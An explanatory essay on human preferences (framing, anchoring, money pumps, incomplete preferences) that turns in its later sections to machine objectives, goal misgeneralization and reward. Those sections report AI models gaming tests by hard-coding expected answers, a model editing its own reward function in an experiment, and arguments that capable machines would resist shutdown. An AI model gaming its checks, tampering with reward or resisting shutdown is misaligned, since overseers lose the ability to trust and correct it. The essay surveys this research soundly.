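Wording can change answers even when the method of asking stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose the first programme.

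Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme. Each student saw one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

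In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, which the wording sets. Each additional life saved counts for a little less than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each additional death also counts for less, so 400 certain deaths look worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths.

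The effect has replicated well, though it is smaller than in 1981. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) reports a project that repeated 13 psychological effects, including this one, in 36 samples. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, the effect size was 0.60 in that project and 0.61 in a later survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. An effect of that size means that roughly 65% of people choose the certain programme under one wording and 35% under the other. The original percentages give an effect size of about 1.05. In *Online panels in social science research*, 74% of workers on an online task marketplace chose the certain programme when the wording was about lives saved, and 41% when it was about deaths. About a quarter of them had seen the problem before, but this did not change the size of the effect.

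Critics have questioned whether the two versions are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the first version describes a better programme. In *Exactly*, a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif reported that the effect survives precise wording. Each version of the original text also mentions only part of the certain outcome, either the 200 who live or the 400 who die. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026), DeKay found that adding the missing part does not remove the effect.

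### Arbitrary numbers

In a 2003 paper, the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described an experiment in which social security numbers shifted what people would pay. Business students wrote down the last two digits of their number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each of six products at that price. They then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

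Their answers were still orderly. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. In a related experiment, people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a higher payment asked for more throughout, but everyone tended to ask for more when the noise lasted longer. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" because the first price is arbitrary, but people keep their later prices consistent with it.

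Later studies found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a random number usually changes the price people name.

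Even a modest anchoring effect would matter for how we test preferences. A student could rank the keyboard above the trackball under any anchor and still have no settled preference between the keyboard and $30. An observer who checked only whether her prices were consistent with one another would miss this.

### Changing with time and changing with wording

People also give different answers when asked the same question twice. This is a weaker objection to the idea of a preference order, because someone can have a complete and transitive order at every moment and a different one next week, like the professor whose favourite meeting place depended on the day.

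If Ines has one ranking of the two jobs at noon on Tuesday, she should give that ranking in answer to either of her friend's questions at that moment, despite their different wording. If she would give opposite rankings, at most one of them is the ranking she has.

Asking people the same question over several days measures how much their answers drift. To measure how much answers depend on wording, researchers can randomly assign similar people to two groups and ask each group a different version of the question on the same day, so that drift affects both groups alike. The same tests work on a language model, whose answers may shift with the wording of a question or the position of the options.

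One student in the real-money experiment chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, according to the published transcript of his interview with Lichtenstein and Slovic. Yet he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. His price for the long shot varied, but it was always higher than his price for the safe bet. He made all his choices before he set any prices, so he could have changed his mind once in between. But changes of mind can't explain such reversals in general, because nearly all the changes would have to be towards the long shot.

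Ines may instead have a ranking at each moment, with each question giving her a new one. In that case, neither answer tells us what she preferred before her friend spoke, and anyone who wants to know that is no better off than if she had no ranking.

### Constructed preferences

Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the possible views of preferences with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic sides with the last umpire. He thinks that when options are complex or unfamiliar, people construct a preference on the spot, using whatever method the question makes easy, rather than looking up the answer on a master list.

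On this view, Ines had no ranking of the two jobs before her friend asked. Being asked to choose led her to look for a reason, which she found in the music, while being asked for a salary led her to start from the pay and adjust. Both answers are honest, and there was no earlier ranking that either could misreport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that she could fill in only one way from those she could fill in several. On Slovic's account, Ines has a gap of the second kind, and the form of the question determines how she fills it.

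One student, describing his own answers, told Lichtenstein and Slovic that choosing and bidding gave him "two different perspectives on the problem". Another said that a bet's worth had changed for him once he was no longer comparing it with anything.

The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that people construct all their preferences. Ines would presumably rank the orchestra above the warehouse however anyone asked. Slovic limits the claim to judgements that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about careers, homes and surgical treatments. These are the cases where other people most want to know what someone prefers. Economists who ask the public to put a price on a wetland may be helping to create the value they report. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that such surveys should openly help people build a valuation, one consideration at a time.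 The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a similar difficulty for doctors, who may shape a patient's preference while trying only to inform it.

### Discovered preferences

Plott, who had tried to explain the reversals away, later proposed that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. Under his 1996 "discovered preference hypothesis", people's first answers in an experiment are impulsive, but with repetition and real consequences their choices should come to reflect what they want.

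Some evidence supports this. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One team published its results in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996). Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that this study made reversals less common. In some experiments, the reversals that remain after practice go in both directions about equally often, as random errors would.

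But penalties for inconsistency would also make people consistent if they had no existing preferences to discover. Someone who loses money whenever her prices contradict her choices can avoid the loss by making up a ranking and sticking to it. If each person does have a ranking to discover, practice should lead her to the same one whichever question or price she started with, and showing that people end up consistent doesn't test that.

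Plott would advise Ines to try both jobs and see whether her two answers converge. They might, but a year in an orchestra would also change her, so the ranking she ends with may not be one she had at the start. Also, few people get to practise choosing a career the way traders practise setting prices.

### Preferences beneath error

Behavioural welfare economists study how to help people who make mistakes. Many of them assume that each person has true preferences, which errors of reasoning, attention or self-control can hide. They try to work out what a person would choose without these errors, and recommend policies that give her that outcome.

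Sometimes people clearly have a preference before the question is asked, and answer against it by mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of people chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. Everyone prefers more money to less, so we can say that the 73% made a mistake.

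There is no such check to show whether Ines's true preference is for the orchestra, as her choice suggested, or for accountancy, as her answer to the salary question suggested. An economist could count only choices, and Cailloux and Destercke note that some researchers restrict their theories in this way. That would settle Ines's case by stipulation, but it wouldn't help with the disease problem, where both groups were choosing.

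Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that behavioural welfare economists have never shown that people have consistent preferences beneath their errors. These economists in effect treat each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Infante and his colleagues imagine a man in a cafeteria who takes cake if the cake is at the front and fruit if the fruit is. Even with perfect reasoning, full information and complete self-control, he may feel more like cake when he sees it first, and this involves no failure of reasoning. Correcting his errors therefore might not leave him with a single ranking of cake and fruit.

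The same is true of Ines. She can do arithmetic, she knows what both jobs involve, and she isn't giving in to temptation. We could point out that her answers conflict and ask her to reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter explained how someone could exploit their answers to take points from them repeatedly. The other two kept all their answers and insisted that these reflected how they really felt.

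The nine who changed may have recognised a mistake, or they may have settled a question that had been open. An economist can help Ines in the same way, by correcting errors she would acknowledge, without assuming she has a hidden preference order. If she acknowledges no errors and still gives both answers, the economist has no grounds for telling her which job she truly prefers.

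## Whether a rational agent must have a complete and transitive order

Three of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students changed their answers only when the experimenter explained how someone could use those answers to take points from them repeatedly. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. Many think preferences are irrational if they would lead someone to pay for nothing. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* develops this idea in detail and argues that rational preferences are complete and contain no cycles.

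### The dean's office

In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a new recruit can choose from three contracts. The full professorship pays $5,000, the associate professorship $5,500 and the assistant professorship $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the more prestigious job pays only $500 less. But she prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up.

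She holds the contract for the full professorship. She pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for the assistant professorship, which she prefers. She pays another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. She has lost $60 and holds the contract she started with, so the dean can repeat the trades.

This scheme fails if she knows the three offers in advance. She can see that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would return her to the full professorship with less money. After the first trade she holds the assistant professorship, which she prefers to that outcome, so she refuses the second offer. She ends up having paid $20 for a job she prefers to her original one.

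Gustafsson therefore designs a money pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean announces that she can pay him $20 now to end the meeting and keep the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship at no charge. If she refuses that too, he will make a final offer of the assistant professorship.

She reasons backwards from the last offer. There she would accept the assistant professorship, because she prefers it to the full professorship. Refusing the associate professorship would therefore leave her with the assistant one, which she likes less, so she would accept the associate one. So if she refused to pay now, she would end up with the associate professorship. She prefers the full professorship, even with $20 less, so she pays. Yet she could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. With a long enough series of offers,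 the dean could charge her more than $1,000,000.

The argument needs six premises:

1. If she prefers one option to another, there is some sum, perhaps tiny, that she would pay to get it.
2. She predicts her later choices and takes them into account.
3. What she may rationally choose at any point depends only on what can still happen, and not on what she has already turned down.
4. It is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.
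5. Preferences that would force someone to be irrational in any possible situation are irrational in every situation.
6. The dean's series of offers is possible.

Premise 5 makes it irrelevant that few deans behave like this, because Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational can't depend on whom she happens to meet. He isn't warning people that circular preferences are expensive.

Some critics think such arguments would also show that it is irrational to prefer more money to less. Suppose a trader offers an agent a little more money each time, forever, but an agent who never stops must return all of it and pay a penalty. An agent who just prefers more money to less would seem to accept every offer and lose money. Gustafsson answers that the agent can foresee this, so rationality can't require accepting every offer. He only sketches what the agent should do instead.

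### Sticking to a plan

The recruit could decide to refuse every offer and then keep to that decision. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. This conflicts with premise 3, because her earlier plan is her only reason for refusing the last offer, a job she would otherwise take.

Gustafsson considers several ways the plan could work. The agent might still prefer the assistant professorship when the dean offers it, but refuse it anyway. She would then be acting against her own preference, which already takes account of everything she cares about. Or adopting the plan might change her preferences, so that she no longer wants the assistant professorship. She would then escape by giving up her cyclic preferences, and the argument's conclusion is that she should give them up. If adopting the plan instead makes her unable to accept later offers, she has an option that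 was not in the original story, and the dean could charge her for using it.

She might also care about keeping to her plans, or about not being exploited. Her options at the last offer are then "take the assistant professorship and break my plan" and "keep the full professorship and honour my plan". Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because at the last offer her reasons for making the plan no longer apply and the chances she gave up are sunk costs.

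This reply goes beyond logic, as Gustafsson accepts, because it restricts what a rational person may care about. Many people value keeping their resolutions. A defender of resolute choice can also point out that the recruit who keeps to her plan gets the full professorship and keeps all her money, while the one who reconsiders at each step ends up $20 poorer. The dispute is over whether to judge her choices one at a time or her plan as a whole.

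### Circles that look reasonable

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never move down. Advancing seems sensible every week, since he gains the money and feels no worse. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

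This man, whom Quinn called the self-torturer, prefers each setting to the one below it, but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. None of these preferences looks foolish, but Gustafsson's pump works on circles of any length. Suppose the device is still off, and a trader will offer the man setting 1,000 with its $10 million, then 999 with its $9.99 million, and so on down to setting 1. At the last offer, he would take setting 1 over 0. Knowing this, he would take setting 2 at the offer before that, and by the same reasoning he would take setting 1,000 at the start. Since he prefers 0 to 1,000, he would pay a large sum to cancel the offers, although he could refuse them all for free.

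Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there, even though he would then prefer to go one setting further. This is a form of resolute choice, so Gustafsson's objections apply to it.

We could instead deny that neighbouring settings feel exactly alike. Gustafsson discusses a coffee drinker who compares cups with one, two and three lumps of sugar and can taste the difference only between one lump and three. She can still tell the first two cups apart indirectly, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup. Similarly, the self-torturer may find that setting 501 feels worse than some much lower setting, while setting 500 does not. If each step does a little harm and the harms add up, at least one step must do more harm than $10,000 is worth to him, and he should refuse it.

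The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that "better than" may not be transitive. His example is a series of pains that starts with a period of torture. Each later pain is slightly milder but lasts much longer, and the last is an occasional mosquito bite over an enormously long life. Most people think each pain is worse than the one before it, but most also think the torture is worse than the mosquito bites. Temkin thinks that length and intensity both matter when two pains are similar, but that no number of trivial pains adds up to torture. His opponents reject one of the judgements. They say either that enough mosquito bites would be worse than torture, or that at some step the longer pain is not worse.

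Other reasonable circles of preference disappear once we describe the options more fully, as with the dinner guest and the last apple. In one of Gustafsson's cases, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, but the last only because he would feel like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home. The self-torturer's circle is harder to remove this way, because he cares only about the pain and the money at each setting, whichever setting he compares it with.

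### Swapping across a gap

Showing that gaps in an agent's preferences are irrational takes a different argument. Suppose Ines holds the north branch offer with the extra £500 a year. She has no ranking between that job and the orchestra, so she may swap it for the orchestra. She also has no ranking between the orchestra and the north branch job without the extra £500, so she may swap again, and she will then have given up £500 a year for nothing.

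Many theorists think that a rational person can have gaps in their preferences. Robert Aumann, quoted in Karni and Vierø's *Comparative Incompleteness* (2020), wrote that completeness is "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint". Gustafsson replies that completeness requires less than people suppose. Ines only needs to be disposed to rank any two jobs when she compares them. She doesn't need to have compared every pair already, just as a calculator doesn't need to store the answer to every sum.

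He also admits that the two swaps make a poor pump. Nothing in Ines's preferences compels her to make the second one. If she stops at the orchestra, she has done nothing wrong, and the trader has merely exchanged one job for another. She can also protect herself by refusing the first swap, since it could lead to something worse than she has and can't lead to anything she prefers. Gustafsson thinks rationality requires this kind of caution, and he uses it to build a pump that compels her to pay. Suppose the payments below are too small to make her rank either job above the other:

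| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps the branch job, pays £100 | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | keeps the branch job, pays £200 | goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | gets the orchestra job | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | gets the orchestra job, pays £100 | keeps the branch job, pays nothing |

At offer 4 she has a gap, so she might choose either way. If she refuses offer 3, she might therefore end up paying £100 for an orchestra job she could have had for free, and nothing she could get at offer 4 is better than the orchestra. So if she is cautious, she accepts offer 3. At offer 2 she is then in effect choosing between the branch job less £200 and the orchestra, which is another gap, so again she might do either. If she refuses offer 1, she might pay £200 instead of £100, and she could get nothing she prefers. She therefore accepts offer 1, paying £100 at the start for a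 job she already had.

### Remembering what one turned down

Ines could protect herself with a rule that Elliott Thornley (2023) proposes in *There are no coherence theorems*. Under this rule, she never takes an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. If she refuses to pay £100 at offer 1, she won't pay £200 at offer 2. If she refuses the orchestra job at offer 3, she won't pay for it at offer 4. She ends up with either the branch job or the orchestra job and pays nothing.

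Thornley shows that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and she prefers Y to Z. The rule could make her act against her preferences only by forbidding Y, which it would do because she prefers X to Y. But then she also prefers X to Z, so both remaining options are worse than X. She would have foreseen this and taken X.

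Sami Petersen (2023) proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, the agent considers the whole plans still open and acceptable to it, and picks one that it did not earlier rank below another of them. An agent with gaps in its preferences that follows this rule is invulnerable, even when it is uncertain about future events. Petersen wrote partly in support of Thornley's proposal to give machines such gaps deliberately, so that they would not resist being shut down.

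Gustafsson rejects such rules because they make choice depend on the past. Suppose two people reach offer 4 with the same preferences and the same options, but only one of them has been through the earlier offers. Thornley's rule requires her to keep the branch job but lets the other person choose either job. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in her paying £100 for the orchestra job, since she doesn't rank it below the branch job. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that following the rule is irrational, since keeping the branch job isn't against her preferences either. Gustafsson's argument depends on her being free to break the rule, but Thornley wants to predict what capable machines will do, so he needs only that a machine could reliably follow it.

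Another objection is that the rule makes an agent act as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Once Ines has given up the raise to take the orchestra job, she will refuse every later offer of the north branch without the raise, so anyone watching would conclude that she prefers the orchestra. A critic commenting on Petersen's article argues that the agent in it picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Someone worried about what a machine will do would take little comfort from knowing that it could have picked a different plan.

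Petersen compares his agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but its choice of direction was arbitrary. He also shows that gaps can't all disappear in this way, even when the agent keeps meeting offers it never expected. Suppose its options fall into separate groups, and it can rank any two options within a group but none across groups. However many offers it meets, at least one option in each group remains open to it, and its choice among these is still arbitrary. This result doesn't cover Ines's four jobs, which don't separate into such groups because she ranks the warehouse below both the branches and the orchestra.

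### Gambles between unranked options

Gaps in a preference order also cause problems when chance decides the outcome. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) describes a shopper who always prefers more fruit, but does not rank keeping what she has against trading two oranges for four apples, or against trading two apples for four oranges. A fair coin will decide which trade she makes. On average she gains one apple and one orange, which she would like, so it seems she should prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has. But however the coin lands, she will get a trade that she does not prefer to keeping what she has.

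Someone with complete preferences never faces this conflict. Lederman proves that, given some other plausible conditions, preferences with gaps of this kind can't satisfy both the independence axiom and the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. He keeps the principle and gives up independence. Theorists who represent gaps with several utility scales do the opposite.

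*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses a related puzzle. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes holds the north branch contract and which holds the orchestra contract, and someone then adds £100 to the left envelope. Ines has an even chance of either job whichever envelope she takes, but the left also gives her £100, so it seems she should take the left. Yet however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the left envelope's contents to the right's. The paper argues that she is still required to take the left. That seems right, because she doesn't know which job is where, so the £100 is the only difference she can act on. Neither puzzle shows that gaps are irrational, but anyone who allows gaps has to give up a principle about gambles that looks obvious.

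### Whether capable machines would have utility functions

AI safety researchers have used similar arguments to predict what advanced machines will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argued that an agent that never follows a dominated strategy must behave as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Capable machines presumably won't waste what they value, so on this view they will be expected utility maximisers. Researchers often add that such machines would tend to seek power and resist being shut down. Calling a machine an expected utility maximiser is informative only if its utility function is over outcomes, since any behaviour maximises some function over complete histories.

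Yudkowsky and others said that "coherence theorems" establish the link between avoiding dominated strategies and maximising utility. Thornley looked up the theorems they cited and found that none of them does:

| Theorem | What follows from it | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | does not mention any loss from breaking an axiom |
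| Savage | a similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | does not mention any loss either |
| Dutch book theorems | an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | covers beliefs, not preferences among outcomes |
| Complete class theorem | a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | assumes preferences are already complete and transitive |

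Only the last two concern dominated strategies, and neither rules out gaps. Thornley also traces the claim to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro overlooked gaps.

In a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, a critic called the title unfair because people still call Kenneth Arrow's result, that no voting system can satisfy a certain list of conditions, an impossibility theorem even though they dispute the conditions. Thornley answered that he was using the term as earlier writers had. Whether the claim is true matters more than what it is called, and *Let's look for coherence theorems*, which states the claim more precisely, also concludes that it is false in general.

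John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) offer a different argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. They imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can veto a swap. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but do not rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so neither swap ever happens.

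They could do better by signing a contract. Each man gives up his veto with some probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose the contract moves them from mushroom to anchovy 5% of the time and from anchovy to pepperoni 5% of the time. Overall, mushroom becomes 5 percentage points less likely and pepperoni 5 points more likely, so each man's expected utility rises by 0.05. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to fill them.

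Thornley raises a general dilemma for money-pump arguments against preference gaps, including this one. If an agent with gaps can foresee later offers, it can avoid dominated strategies by following a rule like his, without filling the gaps. If it can't foresee them, it may lose out, but so may an agent with complete preferences that also lacks foresight, so the loss doesn't show that anything is wrong with its preferences.

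The two pizza eaters don't fit neatly into either case, because they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and reply that it could describe a short-sighted system shaped by a more far-sighted designer or training process. A machine could realistically lose the gaps in its preferences this way, but the pressure to lose them would come from whatever the designer or training process rewards.

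If the pair did look ahead throughout, they could choose a plan that neither could improve for himself without making the other worse off. When they are free to randomise, any such plan maximises some weighted average of their two utilities. An observer could therefore describe them as a single utility maximiser, but their preferences don't determine which weights they should use. A behaviourist may say that their preferences are now complete, while a mentalist can say that the gap remains and that they picked the weights arbitrarily.

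The case against circles is stronger because it doesn't depend on ruling out gaps. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. But he also has a money pump that works without assuming completeness, against any circle of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference. It still needs the premise that past choices don't matter, so a resolute chooser can resist it. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that avoiding such circles is enough for rationality. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura showed that preferences avoid them if and only if they can be extended to a complete and transitive order. Ines's original ranking of the four jobs passes this test, but her circular ranking fails it because adding comparisons would never remove the circle.

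## How a programmed objective differs from a preference

Some machines have a ranking written in their code, where an engineer can read it. An objective function is a quantity that a program computes, or that a training process raises or lowers. Its values are numbers, so it ranks everything it scores completely and transitively, without the gaps and cycles found in people's preferences. Whether this ranking counts as the machine's preferences depends on where it is stored and whether the machine uses it when it acts.

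### The queen that came out early

A traditional chess engine scores positions with an evaluation function that its programmers wrote by hand. The function might give nine points for a queen and one for each pawn, with small additions for such things as a safe king. To choose a move, the engine searches several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that secures the best score against the opponent's best replies. The code therefore contains an ordering of positions, which the engine uses many times before every move.

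The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a chess programmer complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but the program contained no line about bringing the queen out early.

Rules about other things can produce such a tendency. Suppose an evaluation function adds a tenth of a point for each move open to the queen. After both sides have advanced their king's pawns two squares, White's queen has four moves from its home square. It would have thirteen from h5, so bringing it out there gains 0.9 points at once. But Black can then attack the queen with pieces that Black needs to bring out anyway. An engine that searches only a few moves ahead may miss this.

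If preferences are dispositions, as Guala holds, this engine may have a preference that nobody wrote down. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on inner representations. McDermott reports in *The Logic of Qualia* (2014) that Fodor accepted that the rule about the queen in Dennett's example could emerge from lower-level rules, but insisted that the program must represent the board explicitly, because those rules operate on it. On this view, a machine must represent its options in some form but need not store a ranking of them.

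### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and receives a number, the reward R(s, a). The total reward for an episode of T steps is R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T), often with later rewards counted for less. The agent's policy, which maps states to actions, is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers called weights. The training program adjusts these weights so that actions that led to higher totals become more probable.

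A reward function ranks every possible episode, but it is part of the training program. Developers could delete it after training, and the policy would act as before. Any ranking that still guides the agent must be in its weights, and that ranking may differ from the reward function's.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent's preference can differ from its programmed objective. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the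 level.

The reward function correctly ranked getting the coin above missing it. But in training, running to the right earned exactly as much as going for the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. The agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents could find the coin anywhere after training on levels that varied its position only within the last fifth.

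Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the reward function that an agent appears to optimise. More than one reward function may fit the same behaviour, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The CoinRun agents might have been heading right or for the wall at the end. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agents reached it 114 times, and every time they passed through and kept going right.

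This test also exposed a second ordering inside the same system. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. These estimates help train the actor. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest for states just in front of the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. The reward function ranked the coin highest, the critic ranked the wall highest, and the actor went right. An engineer who looked inside the system for a ranking of states would find the critic's and wrongly predict that the agent stops at the wall.

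Langosco and colleagues propose a way to test whether an agent that always runs right has a goal or is only repeating a movement. They compare how well the agent's path is explained by the pursuit of some reward and by a fixed routine. They tried this on policies in a small grid world. One policy travelled reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing some reward. Another got stuck when it started from a new square, and its probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

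Training can also leave an agent with a tendency on a question its designers never considered. In another experiment, agents that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, because yellow and the line shape had always appeared together.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

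In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued that training will not usually produce a reward optimiser. He uses the term for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Many people expect instead that a capable enough agent will come to pursue reward itself, perhaps by seizing the button that delivers it.

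His argument begins with the mechanical effect of reward, which is to make some actions more likely in some situations. Suppose a robot receives a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which were those for recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in. It would strengthen computations about reward only if the robot already had some and acted on them.

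Training selects for agents that receive a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at genetic fitness. The CoinRun agents fit this pattern, since they learned to pursue something that had accompanied the reward.

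The proofs that certain learning algorithms end up with a reward-maximising policy rely on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as thorough exploration of every option. Under such conditions, a person who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually have to cross the world to take it, but real people can avoid ever trying it. An agent that already aims at tidy floors even has a reason not to press the reward button, if it can foresee that doing so would change its aim.

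Critics think the argument covers too few systems. Turner developed it for methods that adjust a policy directly. Other agents learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan, choosing the actions they predict will earn the most reward. They use these predictions as they act, much as a chess engine uses its evaluation function. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum thread about the essay, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A network trained without a planner might also learn to plan internally, so the training method alone doesn't determine whether reward is the target. Turner suspects the important factor is how much of an agent's computation is search done while it acts.

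Turner also argued in the essay that an agent learns about reward too late for it to become the agent's main goal. He withdrew this argument in a later post because a language model learns the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. He also worries that models have learned a stereotype of clever machines that always pursue reward, and may imitate it. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

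The evidence from language models is hard to interpret. Language models often cheat at tasks, for example by writing a program that only returns the expected test answers. Turner calls this specification gaming, because the model has found an unintended way to complete the task. This doesn't show that the model aims at the reward signal. He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

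That result concerns tampering, but a model could choose every action to raise its score and never touch the reward function. Turner accepts this, and says that researchers have no reliable test for why a model acted as it did. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. The experiment also dates from 2024, and models have become far more capable since. His more modest claim, that we can't infer that a system aims at reward just because it was trained with reward, is easier to defend.

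### Scores from comparisons

In the first stage of a language model's training, the objective is the probability that the model assigns to the words that actually come next. This objective ranks predictions, not jobs or medical treatments, although many people in the training text do rank those.

In the second stage, annotators read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers usually assume that these picks follow the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

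P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, an annotator picks A half the time. This rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and to 88% if it is 2 higher.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request and an answer and outputs a score. Developers adjust its weights to maximise the sum of log P(chosen answer over rejected answer) across all comparisons, which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model. The reward model can then score answers that no annotator has read, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

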